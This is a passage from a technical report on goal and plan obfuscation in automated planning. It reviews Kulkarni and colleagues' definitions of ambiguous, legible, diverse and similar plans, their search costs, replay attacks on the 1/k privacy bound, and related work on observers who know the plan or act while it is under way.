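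Their earlier version has a more demanding comparison, on fewer and smaller problems. Ambiguous plans had to keep all five goals possible, while legible plans had to rule out two. There was no defence against replay attacks to slow down the ambiguity search. In Blocksworld, Kulkarni and colleagues found ambiguous plans in 32 seconds on average and legible ones in 204. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the times were 56 and 383 seconds. In Storage, where hoists move crates, they were 38 and 14 seconds, so legible plans aren't always slower to find, even if the worst case is harder. Run times also varied a lot from problem to problem. The standard deviation for ambiguous plans in Blocksworld was 82 seconds, more than twice the average.

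In those earlier experiments, the legibility search found no plan for three of 15 Blocksworld problems and one of ten Gripper problems. Kulkarni and colleagues call these four problems unsolvable, but they ran only the first round of the outer loop, at Δ = 1, which can miss plans that exist. Some of the four may therefore have a legible plan.

The 2019 experiments raised Δ, but most of the solutions were still found at Δ = 1. This is useful in practice because the later rounds are much larger. It is weaker evidence about whether those rounds are needed, because problems that require a high Δ are also more likely to time out and be left out of the count.

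### Later planners and larger problems

*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* reused the same search for an agent with two observers. The search reached the 20-minute limit on 7 of 90 problems from Logistics, Driverlog and five-block Blocksworld. The paper also includes an integer program, which did not run on these domains.

Persiani and Hellström instead had an existing planner generate up to 200 plans for the true goal, scored each for legibility, with an optional penalty for length, and picked the best. Their observer sees some or all of the details of the actions and expects the agent to be efficient, so their problem differs from that of Kulkarni and colleagues. They report no run times either.

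Their results show that the extra length of legible plans depends on what the planner is told to optimise. Across nine domains, the most legible of 200 plans scored 1.54 times as high as the optimal plan and was 2.09 times as long. With a moderate penalty for length, these ratios fell to 1.16 and 1.36. In Blocksworld without the penalty, the chosen plans were about six times as long as the optimal ones, because the agent could keep raising its score by repeating a loop of actions.

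Generating plans and then checking them would work for *j*-legible plans too. A planner could produce a few hundred plans for the true goal, run the belief update on each and keep any that left at most *j* goals possible. This method would be incomplete, since it could miss a *j*-legible plan that exists, but it would need only one sequence of belief updates per plan instead of one update for every node in a search.

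Translating the problem into classical planning may be a better way to find k-ambiguous plans, though Kulkarni and colleagues did not test this. Since *k* runs are enough to prove ambiguity, one could give a classical planner *k* copies of the domain, one for the true goal and one for each decoy. The planner repeatedly picks a token, and every copy then has to take an action that produces it. When each copy has reached its own goal, the actions in the true goal's copy form a k-ambiguous plan. For *k* = 3, the largest Blocksworld problem would grow from 89 fluents and 144 actions to about 270 fluents and 436 actions, but the planner would never have to compute a belief. The compiled plans would be about four times as long, with one step to pick each token and three to act on it, so it isn't certain that this would be faster. However, the search could use classical planners that are much faster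 than Pyperplan. The method does not work for legible plans, which depend on every run with the same tokens.

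## Hiding or showing the steps when the goal is already known

An observer may know an agent's goal and still want to know how the agent reaches it. For example, someone who knows that the port will load a red crate and receive a delivery may want to know what is being delivered. Kulkarni and colleagues cover this case by putting only the true goal in the set of candidate goals. In *plan obfuscation* the agent hides its actions from an observer who knows the goal, and in *plan legibility* it reveals them.

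The term "plan legibility" is easy to misread because Persiani and Hellström use it for plans that reveal the goal. Kulkarni and colleagues use it for something closer to predictability, as *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out. But while a predictable agent does what the observer expected in advance, a legible plan in Kulkarni and colleagues' sense only has to let the observer reconstruct the actions from the tokens afterwards, even if the tokens themselves are surprising.

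### Diverse plans and similar plans

Both definitions use the belief plan set, which contains every run that is consistent with the observed tokens. They also use a distance δ between two plans, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), and a threshold *d*.

- A plan is *ℓ-diverse* if its belief plan set contains at least ℓ runs and every two of them are at least *d* apart.
- A plan is *m-similar* if its belief plan set contains at least *m* runs and every two of them are at most *d* apart.

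In both cases every run in the set must reach the goal, and ℓ and *m* must be at least 2.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* illustrates hiding and showing a plan's steps with a robot that has to fetch a medkit and treat a victim. The observer can count the robot's steps but can't tell which squares it crosses. One medkit is two steps away, and only two routes of that length lead to it. The other is four steps away, with many possible routes. The robot takes the near medkit to show its route and the far one to hide it.

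### How far apart two plans are

The experiments in the 2019 paper used *action distance*. If A(*p*) is the set of actions in plan *p*, then

δ(*p*, *q*) = 1 − |A(*p*) ∩ A(*q*)| / |A(*p*) ∪ A(*q*)|

In words, it is the share of all the actions used in either plan that the two plans don't have in common.

In the port example, the sequence load-then-acquire fits three runs. Each loads the old red crate and then receives a new crate, which is red, blue or green. Any two runs contain three distinct actions and share one of them, so the distance between them is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. This is above *d* = 0.25, so the plan is 3-diverse. It is also 1-legible, which shows that a plan can make the goal obvious while hiding one of the steps.

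In *Implicit Robot-Human Communication in Adversarial and Collaborative Environments*, the earlier version of the framework, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) also tried two other measures. All three measures go back to *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans* by Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007), who wanted planners to offer users a choice of different plans. *Causal-link distance* applies the same formula to causal links, each of which records that one action produces a fact another action needs. *State-sequence distance* compares the two plans' states step by step and averages the distances, counting 1 for each step that only the longer plan has.

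The measures can disagree widely. The table compares the run that receives a blue crate with the one that receives a green crate. The link counts include links from the initial state and links to the goal, following Srivastava and colleagues. Three facts describe the final state: red is aboard, a delivery has arrived, and a crate of a certain colour is on the dock.

| Measure | What the two runs have in common | Distance |
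|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 of 3 actions | 0.67 |
| Causal link | 3 of 5 links | 0.40 |
| State sequence | The whole state after step 1, then 2 of 4 facts after step 2 | 0.25 |

With an upper limit of 0.50, load-then-acquire is 3-similar by the second and third measures but not by the first. Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, also complain that earlier measures in general can give inconsistent results on the same plans.

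Action distance also ignores order. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, one plan takes three actions in parallel and another takes the same three in sequence. The action distance between the two plans is 0, although the agent passes through different states. Srivastava and colleagues still found action distance a good first choice, because plans that differed in their actions usually also differed in their states and causal links, while the reverse was less likely.

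### Searching for these plans

Kulkarni and colleagues reuse Algorithm 1 with a new goal test and new heuristics. The test passes when at least ℓ (or *m*) runs in the belief plan set reach the goal and the distances are within the limit. This is weaker than the definitions, which require every run in the set to reach the goal. A limit on plan cost ensures that the search ends.

The heuristics, with *h*_true(*s*) again for the estimated distance from the agent's state to its goal, are:

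- ℓ-diverse: *h* = *h*_true(*s*) − *d*_min
- m-similar: *h* = *h*_true(*s*) + *d*_max

Here *d*_min and *d*_max are the smallest and largest distances between any two runs in the belief plan set so far. Since the search tries low values first, it prefers runs that are far apart in the first case and close together in the second.

But the preference is weak, because the first term counts actions and may be 10 or 20, while a distance is never more than 1. The distance term mainly breaks ties between nodes that are about equally close to the goal. The 2018 version instead compared nodes first by the distance between runs, then by the number of runs (more was better), and last by how close the agent was to its goal.

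Both 2019 heuristics drop the number of runs, so they tend to favour small sets, because adding a run can't raise the smallest distance or lower the largest. For m-similar plans, the ideal *d*_max is 0, which a set with a single run would have, but the goal test rejects that set for being too small.

### What the searches cost

Kulkarni and colleagues set both ℓ and *m* to 3. They required diverse plans to be at least 0.25 apart and similar plans to be at most 0.50 apart. They used the same three domains as in their experiments on goals. The table shows averages.

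| | Blocksworld | Logistics | Driverlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a 3-diverse plan | 141 s | 100 s | 112 s |
| Time for a 3-similar plan | 101 s | 45 s | 59 s |
| Length of the 3-diverse plan | 10.8 | 25.9 | 13.6 |
| Length of the 3-similar plan | 11.3 | 27.9 | 13.0 |
| Length of the optimal plan | 9.6 | 23.7 | 11.2 |

Both searches were faster than the searches for ambiguous and legible goals, but still much slower than ordinary planning. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the time to maintaining the belief plan set at every node. That set can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and the planner has to compare its members in pairs, of which there are 4,950 in a set of 100 plans.

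Similar plans took 28 to 55% less time than diverse ones. One likely reason is that close runs tend to come in small sets, which take less work to maintain. But in the 2018 experiments, similar plans took longer in the Gripper domain with action distance, at 329 seconds compared with 176 for diverse plans. Times also varied with the distance measure. In Blocksworld, diverse plans took 123 seconds with action distance, 174 with causal links and 571 with state sequences.

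The diverse plans were 9 to 22% longer than optimal ones and the similar plans 16 to 18% longer, though some of the extra length may again come from the greedy search. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how far apart the runs were or how many fitted each plan's tokens, so the results don't show how well the plans hid or revealed the agent's steps.

### Where the definitions go wrong

The 2018 version gives an example of each kind of plan, again for the tower with B on C, C on A and A on D, where the goal is to have A on B. The example of an m-similar plan is the shortest plan, which has six actions. Three runs are consistent with its tokens, one for each block that A may end up on.

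An observer who knows the goal can rule out two of these three runs and so knows every action the agent took. No plan could be more legible, but this one doesn't meet the definition of an *m*-similar plan, because two of the runs miss the goal. It also fails the weaker goal test because only one run reaches the goal and *m* must be at least 2, which means a qualifying plan always leaves the observer in some doubt.

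*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* has the same problem. It describes the aim of plan legibility as limiting the observer's uncertainty to "at most m similar plans", but its formal definition requires at least *m*. Its example of a legible plan, the trip to the near medkit, leaves only two possible routes, so it would not meet the formal definition with *m* = 3, the value used in the experiments.

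The example diverse plan has eight actions. After taking B off the tower, the agent puts C on top of B, lifts it off again and then carries on as before. Nine runs fit the tokens, but only two reach the goal. In one, the agent briefly puts C on B, and in the other it puts C back on A. These two runs share six of nine actions, so the distance between them is 0.33. The plan passes the 2018 goal test for ℓ = 2 because that test counted only the runs that reach the goal.

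The plan doesn't meet the definition, though, because the other seven runs miss the goal. Two of those seven are only 0.125 apart, so with *d* = 0.25 the plan would fail the 2019 goal test as well. An observer who knows the goal has already ruled those runs out, so neither fact helps them.

The minimum distance between possible runs can be a poor measure of obfuscation even when all of them reach the goal. Suppose a ship at the port has room for two crates, four crates are on the dock, and everyone knows that the agent's goal is to fill the ship. The observer sees "load" twice. Twelve runs fit, all of them reach the goal, and six different pairs of crates could be aboard. This is good obfuscation, but the plan isn't even 2-diverse, because loading crate 1 and then crate 2 uses the same actions as loading them in the opposite order. The distance between those two runs is 0, so the minimum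 is also 0, even though the observer learns nothing from their being alike.

As a result, changing what the observer can see may have the wrong effect. A plan can stop being ℓ-diverse under a coarser sensor, because the observer has to consider more runs and one of the new runs may resemble an old one. A sharper sensor lets the observer rule out runs, which may leave fewer than *m*, so that the plan is no longer m-similar. Goal ambiguity and goal legibility don't have this problem.

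A plan can also have both properties. With the thresholds from the experiments, a plan is both 3-diverse and 3-similar if it leaves three runs that are all between 0.25 and 0.50 apart. Load-then-acquire is one such plan when distance is measured between state sequences.

### A possible repair

These problems have a fairly simple solution, although Kulkarni and colleagues don't propose it. Take only the runs that fit the tokens and reach the known goal. Then let *M*(π) be the size of the largest group of these runs in which every two are at least *d* apart. The definitions become:

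- π is ℓ-diverse if *M*(π) ≥ ℓ;
- π is *m*-legible if *M*(π) ≤ *m*.

Under the new definition, a set of runs is diverse if it contains ℓ runs that are far apart, even if other runs in the set are near-duplicates. Srivastava and colleagues defined their original problem similarly. Their planner had to find *k* plans at least *d* apart, no matter how many other plans resembled them. The database notion of l-diversity, from which Kulkarni and colleagues took the name, also allows duplicates. In its simplest form, it requires a group of indistinguishable records to contain at least l different values of the sensitive attribute, but any number of records may share a value.

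With *d* = 0.25 and action distance, the filled ship has *M* = 6, one for each pair of crates. The shortest plan for the tower has *M* = 1, so it is as legible as a plan can be. The eight-action plan has *M* = 2, which matches the brief doubt about where C was.

As with goals, a plan is now *m*-legible exactly when it is not (*m* + 1)-diverse. Also as with goals, a planner could prove diversity from ℓ suitable runs without storing the whole belief plan set, but it would have to account for every run to prove legibility.

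The repair doesn't fix the distance measure, which an agent can satisfy without hiding or revealing anything. In the tower example, when Kulkarni and colleagues gave the observer a sharper sensor that identifies the block in the agent's hand, their m-similar plan grew from six actions to eight, because the agent now put A on the table and picked it up again before stacking it on B. The sharper sensor doesn't change which runs fit the original six actions, and the observer learns nothing more from the detour about where A ended up. But the detour adds two actions that all three runs share, so the largest distance between them falls from 0.29 to 0.22. The 2018 search prioritized a small distance over everything else, which probably explains the detour.

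Research on diverse planning has encountered a similar problem. *Evaluating Diversity in Classical Planning* found that two common metrics failed to identify plans with extraneous actions. Bryce notes in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning* that plans can differ in their actions, links or states and still be semantically identical. He instead compares how they satisfy the problem's disjunctive landmarks, which are sets of alternatives from which every plan must use at least one. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) also argues that structural measures can miss why two plans differ, and proposes measures that use more information about the domain.

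The right distance between plans depends on what the observer wants to find out. Action distance works well when a customs officer wants to know which crates are on the two-crate ship, because the order of loading doesn't matter. If an investigator wants to know which crate went aboard first, the distance between the two loading orders should be large.

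## Plans that stay ambiguous when the observer knows the algorithm

A plan can leave every candidate goal possible and still reveal the true one to an observer who knows the planning algorithm. Suppose deliveries reach the port through a north gate or a south gate, and the observer sees which gate opened but not the colour of the crate. A delivery at either gate followed by "load" leaves red, blue and green possible, so both traces are 3-ambiguous. The agent's planner is deterministic, so it always returns the same plan for the same goal. It breaks ties by using the north gate when the goal is red or blue and the south gate when the goal is green.

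An observer with a copy of the planner can run it once for each of the three goals. If she saw the south gate open, only the run for green matches, so she knows the goal. If she saw the north gate open, the runs for red and blue both match, so she has to guess between them. If the three goals are equally likely, she is right with probability 2/3, higher than the 1/3 one would expect from a "3-ambiguous" plan.

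An observer gains more from a replay attack like this when the planner produces more distinct traces. If a deterministic planner produces *m* distinct traces for *n* equally likely goals, she can guess correctly for only one goal per trace, so her chance of being right is *m*/*n*. If every goal has its own trace, she can always identify the goal, however ambiguous each trace is by itself. In the port without gates, a planner looking for 3-ambiguous plans can only acquire first and then load, whatever the goal, so *m* = 1 and she learns nothing by rerunning the planner.

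Chakraborti and colleagues build this into their definition of a secure plan. A plan is private if it leaves several goals possible. It is also secure if the algorithm would have produced the same tokens for any of those goals. They take the idea from "independence of inputs", a condition in earlier work on secure computation, and credit its use in planning to work on resource-bounded secure obfuscation. Their example is an agent on a grid whose first row the observer can't see. One plan leaves three goals possible and another leaves two, so both are private. But if the algorithm switches from the first plan to the second when rerun with one of the other goals, the switch gives the observer information.

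### Adding randomness

The 2018 version of the framework mentions replay only in passing. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest there that adding random noise to the heuristic would be enough to stop the attack. Noise does help, but it is no guarantee. An observer who can rerun the planner once can usually rerun it a thousand times and learn how often each goal leads to each trace. With equally likely goals, her chance of guessing correctly is then

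(1/*n*) × Σ over traces *t* of the largest P(*t* | *G*) for any goal *G*

With no noise, each of the *m* traces contributes 1 to the sum, which gives *m*/*n* again. Suppose noise makes the planner choose the north gate 80% of the time for red and blue, and 20% of the time for green. The sum is then 0.8 + 0.8, so her chance falls from 0.67 to 0.53. It reaches 1/3 only if all three goals lead to the north gate equally often, and noise in a heuristic does nothing to ensure that.

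The 2019 paper uses randomness in a more deliberate way. To hide its goal, the agent of Kulkarni and colleagues does the following:

1. It draws *k* − 1 decoy goals at random and adds its true goal. The resulting *k* goals make up the decoy set.
2. It picks one member of the set at random, which may or may not be the real goal. This is the *decoy true goal*.
3. It runs Algorithm 1 as if the decoy true goal were its own. The plan has to reach that goal and leave the other *k* − 1 in the observer's final belief.
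4. It keeps the sequence of tokens and throws the plan away.
5. It looks through the belief plan set for a plan with the same tokens that reaches the real goal, and carries out that plan.

At the port with two gates, suppose the real goal is red, *k* is 3 and the agent draws green as its decoy true goal. The planner returns a plan to receive a green crate at the south gate and load it. The agent keeps only the tokens "south gate, load". It then takes a delivery of any colour at the south gate and loads the red crate already on the dock. An agent that wanted blue or green would draw with the same odds, so the north gate opens with probability 2/3 and the south gate with probability 1/3 whatever the goal. The observer's chance of guessing the real goal is therefore back to 1/3.

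The last step always succeeds if the observer knows the initial state. The real goal is in the final belief, so some run with these tokens reaches it, and that run starts from the agent's initial state. If the initial belief contains several states, the only run that reaches the real goal may start from a different state, and the agent can't carry it out. The goal test in Algorithm 1 doesn't check for this.

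### The proof of the 1/k bound

Kulkarni and colleagues claim that even a perfectly rational adversary with unlimited computing power can infer the true goal with probability at most 1/*k*. Most encryption offers a weaker kind of guarantee, because it relies on some calculation being too slow to carry out.

The adversary can run the algorithm with each goal in the decoy set until she finds the one that produced the tokens. But the agent picked that goal at random from the *k* goals in the set, so it is the real one with probability 1/*k*.

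This shows that the decoy true goal is a poor guess. It doesn't show that there is no better one. For that, we can suppose that the observer has somehow learned both the decoy set *D* and the decoy true goal *d*. By Bayes' rule, the probability she should give to a goal *G* in *D* is proportional to

P(*G*) × P(*D* | *G*) × 1/*k*

The first factor is how likely the goal was to begin with, the second is how likely an agent with that goal was to draw this set, and the third is how likely it was then to pick *d*. If all goals are equally likely, the first factor is the same for every member of *D*. If the agent draws its decoys uniformly, the second is also the same, because each goal has the same number of possible decoy sets. The third is always the same. Each member of *D* therefore has a probability of exactly 1/*k*.

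The observer learns nothing more about the real goal from the tokens, since the planner computes them from *D* and *d* without using that goal. An observer who sees only the tokens has to average over the sets that might have produced them. Each goal has probability at most 1/*k* under any one set, so its average probability is also at most 1/*k*.

The proof also assumes that the observer can't reproduce the agent's random numbers. If she knows the seed of the agent's random number generator, she can replay the draws along with the rest of the computation. The planner is then deterministic to her, and her chance is again the number of distinct traces divided by *n*.

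### What the defence costs

Kulkarni and colleagues timed three versions of the search for 3-ambiguous plans, averaged over the same problems as before.

| | Blocksworld | Logistics | Driverlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the tokens only | 123 s | 159 s | 113 s |
| Find the tokens, then filter the beliefs for a plan | 141 s | 182 s | 123 s |
| Maintain the belief plan set throughout | 197 s | 206 s | 145 s |

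The first version stops before it has a plan for the real goal, so an agent couldn't use it and it serves only as a baseline. The second picks states from the successive beliefs without checking that an action leads from each state to the next, so it sometimes returns a plan that the agent can't execute. Only the third is reliable, and it takes 60% longer than the baseline in Blocksworld, 29% in Logistics and 28% in Driverlog.

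Much of that extra time looks avoidable, because the agent needs only one of the plans that fit the tokens. Once the search has found the tokens, the program could repeat the belief updates for that one sequence and record, for each state in each belief, one earlier state and action that led to it. It could then follow these records back to the beginning from a final state that satisfies the real goal. Storing only one entry for each state in each belief would avoid the exponential growth of the belief plan set. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't test a method like this.

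The defence may also make plans longer. Run time is the only reported difference between the three versions, so the experiments don't show by how much. Each token stands for one action, and every goal in the decoy set needs a run with the same tokens. The plan therefore has to be at least as long as the shortest plan for the most distant of the *k* goals. An agent that could choose its decoys freely would pick ones no harder to reach than its own goal, but here they are drawn at random.

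### Where the bound fails

Kulkarni and colleagues do not test the bound against an observer who uses everything she knows about the draws. The analysis below is original to this report and describes four ways her chance can exceed 1/*k*.

**Some goals are more likely than others.** Suppose there are five goals, and the observer gives red a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. With *k* = 3, a decoy set that contains red has a total probability of 0.8, so red's probability becomes 0.6/0.8, or 75%. This is well above the promised 33%, and also above the original 60%, because the plan let her rule out two alternatives. If the set contained all five goals, she would learn nothing from the plan, but she would still be right 60% of the time by guessing red.

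*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* restates the bound with an extra condition, "provided the goals are independent", but doesn't define independence. The condition may be meant to exclude overlapping goals. If the goals are "red aboard", "red aboard and a delivery received" and "red aboard and the flag hoisted", all three put red aboard, so an observer who only wants to know what is on the ship has her answer. But goals that don't overlap can still be unequally likely, so the condition doesn't make the bound hold in the example with five goals.

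**The choice of decoys depends on the true goal.** Kulkarni and colleagues' definition of goal obfuscation lets the agent choose its decoys "to maximize the obfuscation", although their algorithm draws them at random. In the earlier example, an inspector wants to know whether the ship carries ammunition. Red and blue crates hold ammunition, and green ones hold grain. With *k* = 2, an agent might sensibly pick a decoy of the other kind. If the goal is red or blue, it picks green. If the goal is green, red and blue are both suitable, and it always picks red.

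Suppose the final belief contains exactly the two goals in the set. If the observer finds red and green there, either could be the real goal. If she finds blue and green, she knows the real goal is blue, since an agent that wanted green would have picked red as its decoy. Her overall chance of guessing the real goal is 2/3 rather than 1/2, because there are two distinct sets for three goals. The calculation is the same as for a deterministic planner, with sets in place of traces.

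**The agent draws again after a failure.** Suppose the port has two sheds and no deliveries. The east shed holds red and blue crates, and the west shed holds blue and green ones. The ship has room for one crate, which can't be unloaded. The observer sees which shed the crate comes from but not its colour. Each goal is to have a crate of a particular colour aboard.

With *k* = 2, an agent that wants red can't use green as a decoy, because no trace fits both. If it draws green, it tries again with blue, so it always ends up with red and blue and uses the east shed. An agent that wants green always ends up with blue and green and uses the west shed. Only an agent that wants blue has two workable sets, and it uses each half the time. If the observer sees a crate leave the east shed, red is therefore twice as likely as blue. If she guesses red for east and green for west, she is right with probability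 2/3.

No change to the algorithm could limit her to a 1/2 chance of guessing the goal. Red has to come from the east shed and green from the west, so her rule is right for two of the three goals whatever the agent does when it wants blue. Even when every goal has a 2-ambiguous plan, as at this port, a planner may not be able to use the goals to conceal one another.

When the algorithm has to lower *k*, the bound rises to one over the new *k*. If only some goals require a lower *k*, the small size of the final belief is itself a clue to the agent's goal.

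The bound covers a single run, but an agent may pursue the same goal more than once. Suppose it draws a fresh decoy set for each run, always including the real goal, and the observer's final belief contains exactly the goals in that set. If she knows that the real goal has stayed the same, she can rule out any goal that is missing from any set.

With five goals and *k* = 3, each run uses two of the four possible decoys. After two runs, her list contains only the real goal if the second pair of decoys has nothing in common with the first. There are six possible pairs and only one avoids the first entirely, so the probability is 1/6. After *r* runs it is

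1 − 4 × (1/2)^*r* + 6 × (1/6)^*r*

The second term subtracts the chance that each of the four decoys has been in every set. The third adds back the chance that the same two decoys have been in every set, which the second term subtracts twice.

| Runs observed | Only the real goal is left | The observer's best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

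The last column includes the cases where two or three goals remain and she has to guess. For this attack, she only has to update her beliefs in the ordinary way and compare the results. She doesn't need a copy of the planner.

Comparing runs reveals less if the final beliefs contain extra goals. The goal test requires at least *k* goals, so with coarse sensors all five may remain possible in every run, and the comparison then reveals nothing. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how many goals their plans left possible, so it is hard to say how exposed those plans would be.

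### Fixed groups of goals

An agent can avoid the problem of repeated runs by using fixed decoy sets. Before the agent has a goal, its designer divides the candidate goals into groups of at least *k*. The agent then always uses the group that contains its true goal as the decoy set, so every run gives the observer the same list.

Fixed groups also prevent the choice of group from revealing which member is the true goal. Every goal in a group always produces that same group, so P(*D* | *G*) is 1 for all of them. If the goals are equally likely, each member of a group of size *g* has a probability of 1/*g*, which is at most 1/*k*. If they aren't, some members will be more probable than others, but the designer can reduce the differences by grouping goals of similar likelihood.

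With fixed groups, the agent doesn't need randomness. It can store one sequence of tokens for each group and use it whenever the goal is in that group. The planner is then deterministic, with as many distinct traces as there are groups. Since each group has at least *k* members, the number of traces divided by *n* is at most 1/*k*. This also satisfies Chakraborti and colleagues' definition of security within each group, because the tokens don't depend on which member is the real goal.

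Grouping goals this way gives the agent less flexibility. Five goals can't be split into two groups of three or more, so with *k* = 3 the agent needs a single plan that keeps all five possible. Six goals could form two groups of three, but each group would still need a sequence of tokens that works for all its members. At the port with two sheds, no grouping works even for *k* = 2, because any division either leaves one colour on its own or requires a single trace that fits all three.

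A change in the starting state can also cause problems, because goals that could share a trace from the old state may not be able to share one from the new state. If the designer then regroups the goals, the observer can compare the old groups with the new ones. Agents that travel between the same places every day are constantly exposed to this kind of comparison, so some route planners choose whole sets of routes that account for replay.

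### When the observer knows the plan itself

An observer might have information other than a copy of the algorithm. *What does my knowing your plans tell me?* (Zhang, Shell and O'Kane, 2018) studies observers who know something about the robot's plan before the robot starts. It distinguishes four levels of knowledge, each with a rough counterpart in goal obfuscation.

| What the observer knows in advance | Counterpart in goal obfuscation |
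|---|---|
| The exact plan | An observer who already knows the goal and every step |
| A finite list of plans, one of which the robot will use | A replay attack on a deterministic planner, with one plan per candidate goal |
| Only that the robot is carrying out some plan for a known goal | The observer in plan obfuscation, who can rule out runs that miss the goal |
| Only what the world allows | The observer that the definition of k-ambiguity assumes |

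In Kulkarni and colleagues' work, a plan is a fixed list of actions, so an observer who knew the exact plan would also know the goal. Zhang and colleagues use plans that tell the robot how to respond to what it senses, so the same plan can lead to different actions. Their robot has to hide a fact about its surroundings rather than its goal.

Their example is an autonomous wheelchair that takes its user around the house and avoids occupied bedrooms. A therapist should be able to confirm that the user has been in the yard, but nobody should learn which bedroom a guest is staying in. If the plan involves checking whether the master bedroom is occupied, anyone who knows the plan, knows there is a guest and sees how the wheelchair responds can sometimes work out that the guest is in that room.

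Zhang and colleagues determine what such an observer can infer by taking the runs that fit everything she has seen, removing those that are impossible in the world, and then removing those that are inconsistent with the disclosed plan. Learning more about the plan can only shorten the list. Disclosing a plan therefore harms privacy exactly to the extent that it excludes runs she would otherwise have to consider.

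At the third level, there may be infinitely many plans for the same goal, but one finite graph can contain all the runs those plans could produce. The program works backwards from the goal states and keeps each state from which the robot can be sure of reaching the goal. If the robot is about to act, at least one action must lead to a state the program has kept. If it is about to sense something, every possible reading must lead to such a state.

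Zhang and colleagues tried this on a 12-state model of the house and an eight-state plan. The observer could tell the robot's sensor readings apart but not its actions. The plan met the privacy requirement when she knew only the layout of the world, but not when she knew the exact plan. This is one very small case, but it shows that whether a plan is private can depend on how much the observer knows.

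### Planning for an observer who knows the plan

If the observer will know the plan, the robot has to take that into account when choosing it. This is difficult because whether a plan is private depends on what the observer can infer, which itself depends on the plan.

Zhang, Shell and O'Kane (2018), in *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge*, describe a robot that must check the level of radioactivity in a nuclear facility without revealing which of two types of reactor the facility has. The two types need measuring in different places, so the robot must first find out the type and can't keep it secret by not knowing it.

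If the designer fixes in advance what the observer will know of the plan, a program can track both the true state and the observer's information, and search for a plan that keeps her estimate within the limits at every step. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how long such a plan needs to be, so the search can stop at that length. The robot may have to travel in a loop just to produce the right sequence of signals, which ordinary planning never requires.

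When the observer will know the exact plan, the program has to build the plan and her estimate of the state together. It considers all at once the states she thinks possible and chooses what the robot would do in each. It also chooses a disclosure policy, which sets which events look the same to her, for example by having the robot conceal an action. If two choices made at different points conflict, it goes back and tries others. The program finds a suitable plan and policy whenever such a pair exists, but so far only for small problems.

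The method contains a condition that k-ambiguity lacks. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the plan covers one state in the observer's estimate, it also covers every other state in that estimate. The robot would therefore have produced the same signals in any of the states the observer considers possible. Without that guarantee, a plan can be vulnerable to replay attacks.

### An observer with hindsight

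An observer who keeps a complete record can also revise her view of the past. In *Plans that Remain Private, Even in Hindsight*, Zhang and Shell (2020) describe a household robot that fetches something from the mailbox. The short route goes through the guest bedroom, but if a guest is in there, the robot takes a longer route through the master bedroom and the back yard. Its log records only an "a" for each action and an "o" for each observation. The longer route takes one more move, so a technician who later services the robot, has the log and knows the plan can work out from the log's length whether there was a guest.

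Later symbols can reveal where the robot was earlier, which an observer who tracks only its current position would miss. To model an observer who looks back, Zhang and Shell update past beliefs as well as the current one. Whenever a new symbol arrives, their program deletes from the earlier beliefs any state from which the later symbols could not have followed, and it rechecks the privacy requirement after each deletion. The same check can guide a search for private plans, in which the program adds one action at a time and backtracks whenever a partial plan reveals too much.

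Hindsight doesn't affect k-ambiguity, because k-ambiguity depends only on the observer's final belief and no tokens arrive after that. Hindsight would matter if the agent also wanted to hide where it had been along the way, because a token at the end can reveal where it was at the beginning.

### Eavesdroppers who know about the obfuscation

In control engineering, a system that has to keep a secret often sends its data over a network, and an obfuscator changes the data before anyone else can read it. Wintenberg, Blischke and colleagues (2022), in *A Dynamic Obfuscation Framework for Security and Utility*, consider how to do this while keeping the data useful to its intended recipients. Wintenberg, Lafortune and Ozay (2022), in *Communication Obfuscation for Privacy and Utility against Obfuscation-Aware Eavesdroppers*, distinguish two kinds of eavesdropper. The first doesn't know that there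 is an obfuscator, and to keep her unaware, the obfuscator must send only data that the original system could have sent. The second knows exactly which obfuscator the system uses, so the altered data must remain ambiguous despite that knowledge. Legitimate recipients can still interpret the data because they have coordinated with the sender.

The second eavesdropper corresponds to an observer who runs a replay attack. The first has no real counterpart in Kulkarni and colleagues' framework, where the agent hides its goal by acting differently rather than by falsifying a report. Every trace the agent leaves comes from a genuine plan, so no trace can arouse suspicion by being impossible.

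The 2018 version does resemble an obfuscator in one way, because Kulkarni and colleagues allow the agent "pretend" actions, which produce a token but change nothing in the world. These could solve the problem at the port with two sheds. An agent that wants red loads it from the east shed and then fakes a loading from the west. One that wants green fakes a loading from the east and then loads from the west, and one that wants blue can do either. All three agents now produce the trace "east, west". The observer knows that one of the loadings was fake, because the ship has room for only one crate, but she can't tell which. Her chance of guessing the colour falls from 2/3 to 1/3, even if she has a copy of the planner. This only works if the agent can trigger the sensors without moving a crate.

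## Keeping the goal ambiguous while the plan is under way

A plan that becomes ambiguous only once it is over gives little protection if the observer can act before then. Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017) describes a convoy taking a VIP to one of five destinations, and an observer who will send an assassin as soon as she knows which one. The VIP's safety depends on how close the convoy gets before she can identify the destination. The twelve-action Blocksworld plan discussed earlier would do badly here, because it becomes ambiguous only after the agent has reached its goal.

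Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *The Eater and the Mover Game*, model the observer's response. A Mover has to retrieve resources from one of two sites, and an Eater, who doesn't know which one the Mover wants, can consume resources at either. The value of the Mover's deception is the amount of resources it saves at the true site. Rostobaya and colleagues point out that earlier work on deceptive motion measured only how well a distant observer could infer the goal. The measures in this section also leave out the observer's response and count how long, or how far, the goal stays ambiguous.

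### Goals that are still open

The count *N* doesn't measure ambiguity while a plan is unfinished, because it includes only goals that some state in the belief already satisfies. In the port example, *N* is 0 both after "acquire", when all three colours are still possible, and after "load", when only red is still possible.

An online observer has to work out which goals the agent could still be heading for. In the port, she can do this from the ship's capacity. In Blocksworld, the agent can undo anything it does, so every goal stays reachable after any prefix of a plan, and she can rule goals out only by assuming something about how the agent behaves. Keren, Gal and Karpas call the plans that fit such an assumption *legal plans*. These may be all the shortest plans to each goal, or all plans that exceed the shortest by no more than a fixed amount.

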